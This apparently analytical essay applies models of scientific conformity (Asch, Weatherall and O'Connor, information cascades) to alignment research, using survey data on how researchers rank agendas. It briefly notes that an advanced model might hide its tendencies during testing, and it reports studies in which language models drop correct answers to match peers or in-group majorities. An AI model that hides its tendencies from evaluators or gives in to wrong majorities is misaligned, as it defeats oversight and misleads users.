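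Weatherall and O'Connor's payoff rule can explain the result for easy tasks. If an arm's success rate counts double, the hurdle for switching to B is halved, so higher stakes work like a smaller *k*. The rule cannot explain the result for hard tasks, because higher stakes never strengthen conformity under it. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that uncertain participants relied on others for help finding the right answer. This is informational influence, which becomes more attractive as the reward for being right increases.

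Later studies of payment give mixed results. Franzen and Mader paid half their students one Swiss franc for each correct answer about the lines, and errors fell from 33% to 25%. In online experiments by Bhanot and Williamson, 391 people answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each. Paying them for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often. Trivia is hard in the relevant sense because someone who doesn't know the answer usually can't work it out. These results are therefore compatible with those of Baron and colleagues, but their experiment divided only 90 participants among four conditions, or about 22 in each.

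Scientific questions are usually hard, so scientists who care more about being right may copy each other more. Widespread agreement on an important question therefore does not show that people are afraid to disagree.

### Studies of working scientists

Scientists know their colleagues and may spend years on a topic they choose, so Asch's percentages are not a reliable estimate of how often they conform. Field studies are more realistic, but they rarely separate social pressure from other influences.

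In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied what happened to research fields after 452 eminent life scientists died prematurely. The scientists' collaborators published less in those fields, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. An unexpected death does not change the evidence for a theory, so better evidence probably doesn't explain the timing. But outsiders could have stayed away before the death because they feared disapproval, because they expected hostile reviews, or because the eminent scientist's circle controlled money and jobs. The study is also about who enters a field, not whether people already in it imitate each other.

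Career incentives alone could explain much of why scientists choose topics cautiously. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed millions of biomedical abstracts and found that risky, innovative strategies were rare. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the risk of failing to publish. A scientist who ignored colleagues' opinions would therefore still have a reason to work on established topics. Abstracts also do not show what scientists would have preferred to study.

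Experiments on peer review can help show why people come to agree. In *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* (2019), Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 277 medical school faculty members to score research proposals, then showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers and let them revise their own. Some did, and very highly cited reviewers did so less often than others. Because everyone was anonymous and never met, there was no one to disapprove of the reviewers, so the revisions probably reflect informational influence much more than a wish to fit in.

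In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) randomly varied whether organisers of ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference, asked a paper's most positive or most negative reviewer to open the discussion. They found no evidence that the opener's view swayed the decision. However, the reviewers had already written their own assessments, which may have made them less likely to follow the first speaker.

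### Two histories with several explanations

Conformity could explain the two medical cases that Weatherall and O'Connor use to introduce their model, but so could other causes. Besides the difference between the two clinics, Semmelweis had evidence that women who gave birth in the street on the way to the first clinic were less likely to die than those its student doctors treated. A colleague had also died of a similar illness after cutting himself during an autopsy. But Semmelweis's theory of "cadaverous particles" differed greatly from accepted theories of disease, so other doctors may have started out almost certain that he was wrong.

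An example with invented beliefs shows roughly how long such certainty could last. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a one in a million chance that hand-washing cuts deaths from 10% to 3%, and that otherwise it does nothing. If 3 out of 100 patients die after doctors start washing their hands, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of hand-washing by about 39. After 300 patients with the same death rate, the doctor would think there was a 5% chance that it worked, and after 400, a 69% chance. A strong prior belief can therefore delay acceptance, but not for long if the doctor trusts the data and has no other explanation for the fall in deaths.

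Distrust can cause a much longer delay. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that Semmelweis's odd practices could have made him look like a quack. If the doctor gave Semmelweis's reports a tenth of their normal weight, the same 400 patients would multiply the odds by only about 4, and the doctor would still be almost certain that hand-washing did nothing.

Doctors might also have taken each other's inaction as evidence, reasoning that the leading clinics would have adopted hand-washing if it worked. A doctor who began washing his hands might have seemed to admit that he had harmed earlier patients, which could have hurt him even if he had no wish to match his colleagues.

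The English physicians who opposed variolation were suspicious of it partly because Lady Mary Wortley Montagu was a woman and had learned of it from women in Turkey, which suggests distrust rather than conformity. The reluctance of her physician, Maitland, is better evidence for conformity because he did not doubt the procedure. But he may also have feared losing his livelihood if a patient died.

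The later spread of variolation is just as hard to explain. After Princess Caroline had her daughters variolated, the practice spread quickly among the nobility, especially among people who knew her or Lady Mary. They may have wanted to imitate a princess. They may also have assumed that she would not risk her daughters' lives without good information, or taken the girls' survival as evidence. The smallpox outbreak also gave them a reason to act quickly, regardless of her example. The order in which people adopted variolation fits all of these explanations.

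### How other causes produce agreement

An **information cascade** can look exactly like conformity to an outside observer. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) show how rational people can copy each other even if they have no wish to conform.

Suppose people choose between A and B one at a time. Each person sees the earlier choices and has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue. If the first two people choose A, the third can infer that both their clues favoured A. Even if her own clue favours B, the evidence is two to one for A, so she chooses A as well. Others can't infer her clue from her choice, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position she was. The group settles on the worse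 option about 16% of the time, however many people join.

Everyone in the cascade sincerely believes that A is more likely to be the better option, but a hundred choices of A may rest on only two clues. If someone publishes one new clue in favour of B, the next person whose own clue favours B will choose it. Strong conformity, by contrast, can keep a group choosing A whatever the evidence. In practice, inference and conformity may occur together. Berger and colleagues (2018) found that players in a cascade game copied each other more when they shared a social identity, and Weatherall and O'Connor think conformity could be the reason.

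**Distrust of those who disagree** can also keep people choosing the same option as their allies. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, model agents who treat evidence as less certain when it comes from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. Their main example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection, can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Most physicians doubt it and cite randomised trials in which longer treatment did not help. A minority prescribe long courses and cite studies of macaques that still tested positive after intensive treatment. Both sides seem to want patients to recover and can read the same studies, but the majority considers the minority quacks, and the minority suspects the majority of serving industry.

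In O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrust, agents do what they believe is best, so there is no hidden dissent. They found that distrust can polarize a network of any shape, whereas conformity, in their other model, does so only if the network has suitable cliques. A lasting split in a community where everyone sees everyone else's data might therefore suggest distrust. It would not prove distrust, because Fazelpour and Steel found that conformity can also divide a complete network if agents want to match only their own social group.

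Agreement may come from **shared good evidence**, as it usually does in the baseline model. **Funding and career incentives** can also produce it. If the only available grants are for work on method A, scientists will work on A even if they never find out what their colleagues chose. This differs from conformity because the reward depends on the method, not on how many colleagues use it. The distinction is less clear when colleagues also review grants and decide who gets hired, since their disapproval can then keep someone from getting a job.

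### What would mark out normative conformity

Four observations would suggest that people agree because they want to fit in. The table compares what each cause of agreement would produce by itself, though a community may have several at once.

| Cause of agreement | Private view differs from public choice | More dissent under anonymity | People switch after colleagues do, without new evidence | Stronger when one's own choice is visible |
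|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normative conformity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Information cascade | No, but private evidence may differ | No | Yes | No |
| Strong prior beliefs | No | No | No | No |
| Distrust of those who disagree | No | No | No | No |
| Shared good evidence | No | No | May appear to | No |
| Funding and career incentives | Yes | Yes, if funders and employers cannot identify people | May appear to | Yes, if funders or employers are watching |

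To measure private views, a survey has to ask scientists which option they think is better given everything they know, including what others have chosen. If it asks only which option their own results favour, people in a cascade will seem to disagree privately with their own choices.

Conformity can also produce sincere agreement. If pressure stops a group from testing B early on, its members may all come to believe in A, and a survey would then find no private disagreement.

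Anonymity should reduce social pressure but have little effect on a cascade, because it doesn't change what people know. People must also believe that they are anonymous, and many of Deutsch and Gerard's participants did not. Scientists in a small field may similarly doubt that a survey is confidential if it asks for their employer, seniority and specialty. It is also much easier to make an opinion anonymous than a research programme, since scientists normally publish under their own names. A survey may therefore show what scientists would say without pressure, but not what they would work on.

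**Switching without new evidence** is weak evidence for normative conformity because people in a cascade also follow others' choices. Scientists may also appear to do this when they have heard about unpublished results, or when a funder has changed its priorities and several people respond at different times.

A better test would check whether people follow a colleague whose move tells them nothing about the methods. Suppose an employer reassigns a researcher from method A to method B for administrative reasons, and everyone knows why. Someone who treats colleagues' choices as evidence should ignore the move, but someone who wants to match colleagues would have more reason to choose B.

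People can join a cascade only if they see others' choices, while normative pressure on them depends on whether others can see their choices. A study that makes everyone's choices public changes both conditions at once, so it cannot separate the two causes. Asch came closer to separating them in a version of his experiment where the student heard the group's answers but wrote his own privately. Errors fell by about two thirds.

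Career incentives are the hardest alternative to rule out, because they can produce the same pattern in all four columns. One could look at scientists with permanent jobs and independent money. If they also hide their views, funding is a less likely explanation. If they speak freely, the result is ambiguous, because senior scientists may also care less about colleagues' opinions. A change in funding without a change in colleagues' views would be more informative.

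Work by Baron and colleagues suggests that a larger reward for accuracy should weaken normative conformity but may strengthen informational influence. So if scientists became more willing to depart from common practice when accurate results mattered more to them personally, that would favour the normative explanation.

Identifying the cause matters because, as Weatherall and O'Connor point out, different causes call for almost completely different remedies. Publishing everyone's raw data would help a group in a cascade, because people could see the evidence behind each other's choices. But it would not help a group whose members already know that B is better and are each waiting for someone else to choose it first.

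### How far the models can be trusted

The only result Weatherall and O'Connor call robust is that conformity generally leads a community to make worse choices. They found this in nearly all their networks and settings, and Mohseni and Williams found similar harm in a different kind of model. For their other findings, such as stable polarization, Weatherall and O'Connor claim only a "how-possibly" result. The simulations show that a wish to conform could produce the outcome, but not that it has done so in any real community.

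The agreement between these two models is weaker support than it might seem, because neither covers the situation in Zollman's 2010 model, where agents can combine their separate opinions only by following the majority, and conformity often helps.

Criticism of network models has focused mainly on the Zollman effect. Rosenstock and colleagues found that fewer links help only when the learning problem is difficult, with small groups, few trials and little difference between the arms. More trials make misleading results less likely. An arm with a success rate of 0.55 has a 41% chance of succeeding in half or fewer of its trials with 5 trials, 18% with 100 and less than 0.1% with 1,000.

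Rosenstock and colleagues' criticism applies more to the small differences between networks at very low *k*, which come from the Zollman effect, than to the harm from strong conformity. That harm does not depend on misleading results in the same way, and Weatherall and O'Connor report that the number of pulls was not particularly important for their results.

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2020) made broader changes to one of Zollman's models. They changed how it represents the success of competing theories, how scientists interact and how they choose which theory to pursue. The effect of connectedness then varied greatly with the conditions. Frey and Šešelja conclude that simple models need extensive robustness tests before anyone can say which real situations they describe. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge that many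 of their results also change with the settings.

Agents can change arms freely every round, and this simplification could matter for conformity. Real scientists have equipment, students and grants that tie them to a project. In the earlier example of ten agents, the three on B gave it up after one round. If they had needed several years to switch, they would have kept producing results about B in the meantime. But the same ties could also keep people on A after they learned that B was better, even if they had no wish to conform.

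The size of *k* is also unknown. Asch's experiments show that many people will sometimes give a plainly wrong answer to match a group, but they did not measure how much success a scientist would give up to use the same method as a colleague.

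## How far the model's assumptions hold in alignment research

Like the agents in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, alignment researchers choose among options of unknown value and depend on colleagues for both results and approval. They differ most in their goal, since the agents do best if they all end up choosing the same option, whereas alignment research probably needs several agendas at once.

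### What each part of the model stands for

| In the model | In alignment research | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Agendas, and methods within them | Several agendas can be useful together |
| Pulls | Projects | Projects take months and seldom end in clear success or failure |
| Neighbours | Colleagues, mentors and forum readers | Some people's opinions count far more than others' |
| Conformity payoff | Jobs, grants, mentorship and standing | Some rewards depend on the agenda, not on how many people work on it |

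*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's technical agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems, including scalable oversight. Alignment, control and interpretability emerged from it as separate kinds of intervention. Researchers also choose between methods within an agenda, such as two ways of finding out what a model's internal computations represent. The bandit model fits the choice between methods better than the choice between agendas, because two methods for the same job compete more directly than two agendas do.

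### Where the pressure could come from

A newcomer needs a mentor, money and eventually a job. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, recommends two programmes, MATS and SPAR, that pair newcomers with mentors for a first project. It also lists seven research organisations, many of which run fellowships or visitor programmes, and four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK's AI Security Institute. The list omits the AI companies, which employ many alignment researchers. Even so, a researcher whose work one or two of these funders dislike may not have many others to try.

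People also encounter ideas about what is worth doing before they have results of their own. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes four ways the field develops and spreads its concepts: online community-building (including career advising and web forums), AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Forums are unusual because readers can vote on posts, so an author may learn within hours whether an idea is popular.

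These channels may overlap more in alignment research than in an older discipline. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and suggests they may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. If the same few hundred people read, hire, fund and advise each other, the links that carry evidence will also carry approval, as they do in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

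Researchers who want their community's approval may never consider options that fall outside the field's boundaries. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that disciplinary boundaries affect who works with whom, how people judge research and which trends they take seriously. It finds that members of the AI safety community often treat work on algorithmic bias or misinformation as marginal, although that work also aims to reduce harm from AI.

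All this shows that colleagues and funders could reward conformity, but not that they do. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how researchers experience the pressure, based on a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. The researchers were asked what kept them from doing research with human participants, which is a choice of method rather than agenda. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), survey respondents rated the effect on their careers at 0.93 on average, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding.

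Some interviewees described much stronger pressure. One had mentors who opposed working with human subjects. A doctoral student whose adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores planned to fit in the work they cared about while "on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". Another avoided human studies because she wanted her group to accept her as a theorist. Bo and colleagues conclude that such constraints affect junior researchers most, because they depend most on the people around them. If so, *k* differs between people and is highest for those with the least secure positions.

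In every discipline that Bo and colleagues compared, respondents also valued human research more than they practised it. Lack of time and money would be enough to explain this gap, even though it looks like hidden dissent. One interviewee estimated that computational work costs less than $1,000 a paper, while another had planned a human study that would have cost about $300,000.

### An invented example

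All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose twelve colleagues can affect a researcher's career. Ten use method A to look for hidden flaws in AI models, and two use method B. She thinks a project has a 30% chance of producing a useful result with A and 36% with B.

Colleagues who use her method are more likely to review her papers favourably, recommend her for jobs and apply for grants with her. She would therefore accept a one-percentage-point lower chance of success to have one more colleague use her method instead of the other method. In Weatherall and O'Connor's formula, a colleague switching to her method raises her payoff by 2*k*, so 2*k* is 0.01 and *k* is 0.005.

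Her payoff is 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 for A and 0.36 − 0.04 = 0.32 for B, so she chooses A. Each colleague has little effect on her payoff, but A has eight more supporters than B, so the 0.08 she would lose in conformity by choosing B is more than the 0.06 she would otherwise gain. She would choose B only if *k* were below 0.00375.

A mentor whose opinion counts as much as those of five ordinary colleagues can change the result. If her mentor is one of the two colleagues on B, the hurdle falls from 0.08 to 0.04 and she chooses B. If her mentor is on A, the hurdle rises to 0.12.

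A grant that pays only for method A could keep her on A even if she had no wish to conform. Suppose *k* is zero and the grant is worth eight percentage points of success to her. She makes the same choice as before, but she will respond differently when colleagues move. If conformity were keeping her on A and two of the ten switched to B, the conformity hurdle would fall to 0.04 and she would follow them. If the grant were keeping her there, she would stay, because it would still be worth eight points.

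### Many options and little evidence

Strongly conforming groups in the model did worse as the number of arms rose, and alignment researchers have many arms, or research directions, to choose from. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. Some directions will therefore produce few results even if nobody conforms, and conformity would draw researchers away from directions that already have very few.

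The evidence also makes it hard to tell which method is better. With the success rates in the example, a study would need about 960 projects with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the researcher and her twelve colleagues each finished two projects a year, they would need more than 70 years. If B succeeded 60% of the time, the difference would be much larger, and about 40 projects with each method would be enough.

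This calculation assumes that everyone can recognise a success. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence" problem, because researchers must show that a system will not do certain things, even in conditions that nobody has tested. They cannot ethically let a system cause a catastrophe as a test, and an advanced model might hide its tendencies while being tested. A method can therefore pass every available test and still fail in real use.

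Outsiders may rarely check alignment results. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (a deliberate attempt to make a system fail) of its central claim. This was a small pilot sample that Navaie coded alone, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs up to 27.8%. If every team uses the same flawed test, the errors in their results will not average out as they do in the bandit model. Even researchers who ignore their colleagues' opinions may then all settle on the wrong method.

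Poor evidence also encourages informational influence, since a researcher who cannot judge a method by its results may reasonably ask experienced colleagues about it. The conditions that make alignment research resemble the model therefore also make conformity harder to detect.

Some alignment problems do give quick feedback. Researchers can train a small model to resist misleading prompts and measure the result on a public benchmark the same day. Quick feedback draws people towards measurable problems for reasons unrelated to conformity. One person interviewed by Bo and colleagues described a coworker who ran large studies with human participants and wanted to go back to benchmarks, because they gave a good result within months. Wen and colleagues note that time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer and riskier ones.

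### Who bears the cost of a mistake

If researchers neglect a method that would have made AI systems safer, most of the harm will fall on people outside the field, whereas a researcher who breaks with her colleagues puts her own career at risk. As with Semmelweis's colleagues, this imbalance should make conformity stronger.

People who entered the field to prevent harm may value success more than this suggests. If the researcher in the example valued a successful project at ten times its value to her career, B's advantage would be worth 60 points against a hurdle of eight, and she would choose B.

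But an altruist may also have a reason to conform. If she expects to lose her funding by moving to B, she may stay on A in the hope of doing more useful work later. Her colleagues get no results for B from her in the meantime, just as if she had stayed to protect her reputation.

### Agendas that work better together

Agreeing on one best option is a poor goal when research agendas complement each other. Suppose method A detects 50% of dangerous flaws in AI models, method B detects 55%, and additional teams using the same method find nothing new. If the two methods miss flaws independently, using both detects 1 − 0.50 × 0.45 = 77.5% of the flaws, compared with 55% if every team uses method B.

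| What the field uses | Flaws detected |
|---|---|
| Only A | 50% |
| Only B | 55% |
| Both | 77.5% |

A field that agreed on B would count as a success in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, but here the share of flaws it found would be 22.5 percentage points lower than if researchers used both methods. Agreeing on A instead would widen that gap by only five points. The best outcome would be for some researchers to use A and others B, which counts as polarization in the model. Using both helps only if each method detects flaws that the other misses.

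So complementarity makes the model fit alignment research less well, but conformity is no less of a concern, because pressure to match colleagues could do harm even if it led everyone to the best single agenda. The two-peaked landscape that Sulik and colleagues used fits this problem better.

Agendas may also suit some people better than others, whereas each arm in the model has the same success rate for everyone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) advises funders to consider whether an institution is well placed to do a given kind of research, and suggests that academia may be especially suited to some interpretability research. Researchers at the same university might choose the same agenda because they have similar skills and equipment, not because they want to match each other.

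### Researchers who work on several things

Agents in the model use all their pulls on one arm each round, while researchers often divide their time. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, though the areas were broad, such as technical and governance research.

Spending even a small share of time on an option can keep producing evidence about it. If each of the ten agents who dropped B in the earlier example had instead put a tenth of its pulls into B, the group would have had about 500 more results from B after a hundred rounds.

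But side projects don't remove the pressure to conform. With *k* at 0.1, as in that example, the agents would learn more about B but still do most of their work on A. Researchers must also share what they find. The doctoral student who planned to make unconventional work look conventional would produce some evidence, but colleagues might not recognise it as evidence for a different approach.

### A norm in favour of neglected problems

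Alignment research has a norm that pushes against conformity. *Mind the Gap!* describes the field's direction as heavily influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Effective altruists commonly judge a problem partly by how neglected it is, reasoning that one more person can achieve more where few others are working.

In the payoff rule, such a norm works like a penalty for each colleague who has made the same choice. If the norm takes 0.002 off the researcher's *k* of 0.005, the hurdle in the invented example falls from 0.08 to 0.048, and she chooses B. The norm can therefore change her choice even when it is weaker than the pressure to conform. If it takes off more than 0.005, *k* becomes negative, which Weatherall and O'Connor rule out. She will then prefer B even if she thinks it is slightly worse.

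A strong norm of this kind can also cause problems. In a complete network of ten agents who all have a *k* of −0.01 and all use A, each agent will move to B unless it thinks B is worse by more than 0.18. If they all move, B is the crowded option in the next round, and each agent will go back to A unless it thinks B is better by more than 0.18. The group keeps collecting evidence about both arms but never divides its work between them. Real researchers move at different times and can see who has already moved, so they would probably avoid most of this switching.

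It is unclear how much the norm of working on neglected problems affects choices within alignment research. People can satisfy it by joining the field's most popular agenda, on the grounds that the whole field is small. It may also affect how researchers justify their choices more than what they choose, since a researcher who wants to stay on a crowded agenda can usually describe some part of it as neglected.

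### People who influence more than they are influenced

The model leaves out people like Princess Caroline, but alignment research has people in several similar positions. A funder can change what many researchers work on, the head of a research team can assign projects, and neither needs a junior researcher's approval.

Such people can start a change that anyone else would lose too much by starting. In the invented example, a grant for work on B has to be worth only slightly more than two percentage points of success to persuade the researcher to choose B, because B's own advantage makes up the other six. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* recommends that funders often back "moonshots", projects that will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they worked. A funder who follows this advice makes up for part of what researchers lose by being different.

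Not needing colleagues' approval does not give a funder better evidence. If a funder favours A and everyone follows, nobody produces results on B, and the funder has no more reason than anyone else to reconsider. Several funders with different views would offer some protection, as long as they do not all rely on the same advisers.

### AI systems as researchers

Some of the agents in the network may soon be AI systems, which can converge even though they have no careers to protect. Wen and colleagues had nine AI agents work in parallel on training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, sharing their findings on a forum. The agents soon settled on a few directions when they were free to choose. Assigning each agent a different starting direction kept them exploring more widely, and they made faster progress and reached a higher final score.

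Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also found convergence, but it seemed to do less harm. They had teams of five agents work on ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, and on two problems the agents changed methods when another worked better. The variety of a team's ideas was unrelated to its score, and giving the five agents different human-written directions did not help. Removing the forum on one problem lowered the score, though only one run tested this. The agents got a score for every method, so they behaved more like agents in the baseline model than like conformists. The agents might do worse on problems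 without a reliable benchmark.

Language models follow other models' opinions when they have little other evidence. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that four others all gave the same wrong answer. The models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71.0% on factual questions, where they had no way to work out the answer. Instructions that helped models resist wrong peers also made them less willing to accept correct ones. Asking models to reason first improved both, but only on questions they could reliably solve.

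Group labels also affect conformity. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found that 12 models adopted a wrong majority's answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a label. This rose to 16.4% when the majority shared the model's arbitrary colour group and fell to 4.2% when the majority belonged to the other group. The colours carried no information about accuracy, so the models were not responding only to evidence. When the models reasoned before answering, the unlabelled rate fell to 6.7%.

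Groups of models can also make errors worse. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that peers who agreed on a wrong answer misled models more effectively than peers who agreed on the right answer corrected them. In a case from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents in a highly connected network confidently agreed on a wrong answer within three rounds, although four had started with the right one.

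In all these conformity tests, the models saw other models' answers, sometimes with a short reason, but no experimental data. The results are therefore a better guide to how AI researchers might behave when discussing which agenda looks promising than when comparing benchmark scores.

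## What alignment researchers think, and what they believe their colleagues think

If alignment researchers choose agendas to match their colleagues, some of them probably prefer other work in private. An anonymous survey is the simplest way to look for this dissent. If the survey also asks respondents to guess their colleagues' answers, it can measure pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what most of the group privately thinks.

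Hidden dissent can exist without pluralistic ignorance. Suppose most doctors in a hospital believe in hand-washing but none of them does it. If each thinks the others don't believe in it, publishing an anonymous poll might change what they do. It wouldn't if they already know that most of them believe in it and are waiting for somebody else to go first.

### How researchers rank the agendas

AE Studio, a technology company that also works on alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The researchers used a five-point scale to rate how promising they found various research directions and how much they agreed with statements about the field. They also predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer.

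Respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, followed by work on today's models, such as removing deception or making a model's goals more robust. They were less enthusiastic about plans to have AI systems solve the alignment problem, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, such as research on provably safe designs. They predicted the same order of enthusiasm among their colleagues.

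This counts against pluralistic ignorance about agendas. If many researchers had secretly favoured theory while assuming everyone else favoured interpretability, they would have rated theory higher than they predicted their colleagues would. The method can detect such a gap. When AE Studio put similar questions to about 250 effective altruists, they expected others to consider AI risk one of the most promising causes, but they themselves rated global health and animal welfare higher on average.

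The ratings are also some evidence against widespread hidden dissent, since the agendas researchers rated highly, evaluations and interpretability, are also among the field's main agendas in practice. But averages can hide a large minority. Suppose 30% of researchers think theory is the most promising direction and only 5% work on it. Evaluations could still get the highest average rating, and everyone could predict that correctly, even though at least a quarter of the field worked on something other than their first choice.

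### What researchers got wrong about each other

Respondents were much worse at predicting some of the community's other views.

| Question | Respondents' own views | Their predictions of the community's views |
|---|---|---|
| Are alignment research and making AI more capable mutually exclusive goals? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
| Will there be artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years? | Mostly no | Mostly yes |
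| Should alignment be a more multidisciplinary field? | More than 55% agreed | Lukewarm |
| Will alignment research make significant progress before AGI? | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not particularly hopeful |

They also overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and the ability to collaborate.

On several of these questions, respondents thought the community was more alarmed than they were themselves. This could happen even if nobody hid their opinion. Suppose 30% of researchers expect AGI within five years, and each of them writes four times as many posts about it as a colleague who doesn't. They will write 63% of the posts, and a reader who judges the field by its posts will conclude that most researchers expect AGI soon.

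The error about capabilities could affect what people work on, because some alignment methods also make AI systems more useful. Suppose the researcher in the earlier invented example is considering such a project, and cares as much about her colleagues' opinions of it as she did about their choice of method, so *k* is 0.005. If she thinks nine of her twelve colleagues would object and three would approve, she will choose the project only if it looks better than the alternative by at least 0.06. If she knew that nine would approve and three would object, she would choose it even if it looked worse, by up to 0.06. Telling her what her colleagues think could therefore change her decision without giving her any new evidence about the project.

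This is the clearest sign of pluralistic ignorance in the survey, but nobody asked respondents whether they had dropped a project because they expected disapproval. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers think AI is advancing too fast for alignment work to speed it up much, and wrongly assume that their colleagues worry more about speeding it up. No survey question could test this explanation. Two respondents also complained that the questions about capabilities were unclear.

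Another weakness of the prediction questions is that they asked for a single answer for the whole community. If half the community strongly agreed with a statement and half strongly disagreed, a perfectly informed respondent might reasonably predict "neutral". The predictions would then cluster in the middle, unlike the actual views. Comparing averages avoids most of this problem, and Berg and colleagues suggest that a future survey could ask people to predict the full spread of answers.

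### Which community the predictions were about

An apparent error can also come from the sample. AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through LessWrong, a web forum where much alignment discussion takes place. It offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent and gave $3,720, which implies 93 eligible people. Of these, 37 chose AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. One respondent later wrote that he had filled in the survey largely to help the camp, and was not sure he counted as an alignment researcher.

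Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two or more years in the field. But about 80% had funding for their work, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

A respondent who predicts what "the community" thinks may picture its best-known researchers, who are not typical of the people who answered. Answers to at least one question varied with experience. A reader who filtered the public data found that around 55% of respondents with a published paper supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, compared with around 75% of those without one. If established researchers also had shorter timelines than newcomers, a respondent could predict the established researchers' timelines correctly and still appear wrong when compared with the survey's results.

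The comparison with effective altruists has the same problem. Researchers who run a larger survey of effective altruists objected that the most engaged members in their data do rank AI risk at or near the top. So the people in AE Studio's sample may have predicted their community's views better than it seemed.

Even if the 125 researchers had been a random sample of the field, the 55% in favour of more multidisciplinary work would have a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 64%. There might not be a majority in favour in the field as a whole.

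The anonymised answers are public, as is the code for *alignment survey dashboard*, a tool for exploring them. Since the same people gave their own views and predicted their colleagues' views, the data could show whether those who rate theory highly underestimate how many colleagues agree with them. Such a gap within a minority would be easy to miss in the field's averages.

### Doubts about the field's direction

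Most respondents did not think alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI arrived, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. People who had joined a popular agenda against their own judgement would probably give these answers, so the result is consistent with hidden dissent.

It also fits a field with no hidden dissent. Suppose a researcher works on interpretability and gives it a 30% chance of success, compared with 20% for theory. She will doubt that interpretability is on track, but she still believes it is the best option. If she also thinks the field covers too few approaches, that is a judgement about the field's combined effort. She could want ten more agendas to exist without having the skills or money to pursue any of them.

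To find hidden dissent, a survey would have to compare each person's private ranking with the work that person does. AE Studio's survey did not do this. A survey would also have to ask why any mismatch exists, since the reason could be a grant, an employer's decision or a lack of the right training.

Temperament is another possible reason. Fewer than 15% of AE Studio's respondents showed a strong taste for risk on a standard questionnaire. Cautious people may prefer an established agenda whatever their colleagues think of it.

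Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term. They call these approaches "something of a local optimum", better than nearby alternatives but perhaps not the best overall. Researchers who choose them for prestige are responding to their colleagues' opinions, but those who choose them for measurable progress might do the same if they worked alone. The survey had no question about why respondents favoured a direction, so its results cannot separate these reasons.

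AE Studio also has a stake in the answer, because a finding that the field is stuck on its favourite agendas would support the company's own plans. Berg and colleagues say openly that they are excited about neglected approaches to alignment, and that these would probably fall into the unpopular theory category. Their claim that researchers doubt the field's progress comes directly from the ratings, but their claim about a local optimum is an interpretation.

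In their written comments, respondents came closer to complaining about conformity. According to Berg and colleagues, they described the community as small, insular and too strongly influenced by a few thought leaders, and worried that it had no good way to correct itself. It is hard to say how common these views were, because the company had a language model summarise the comments, then picked out what it considered the main points without counting how many people had made each one. In one question, the company also asked what was neglected in alignment research and why, which invites criticism of the popular agendas.

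### Researchers and forum readers in 2026

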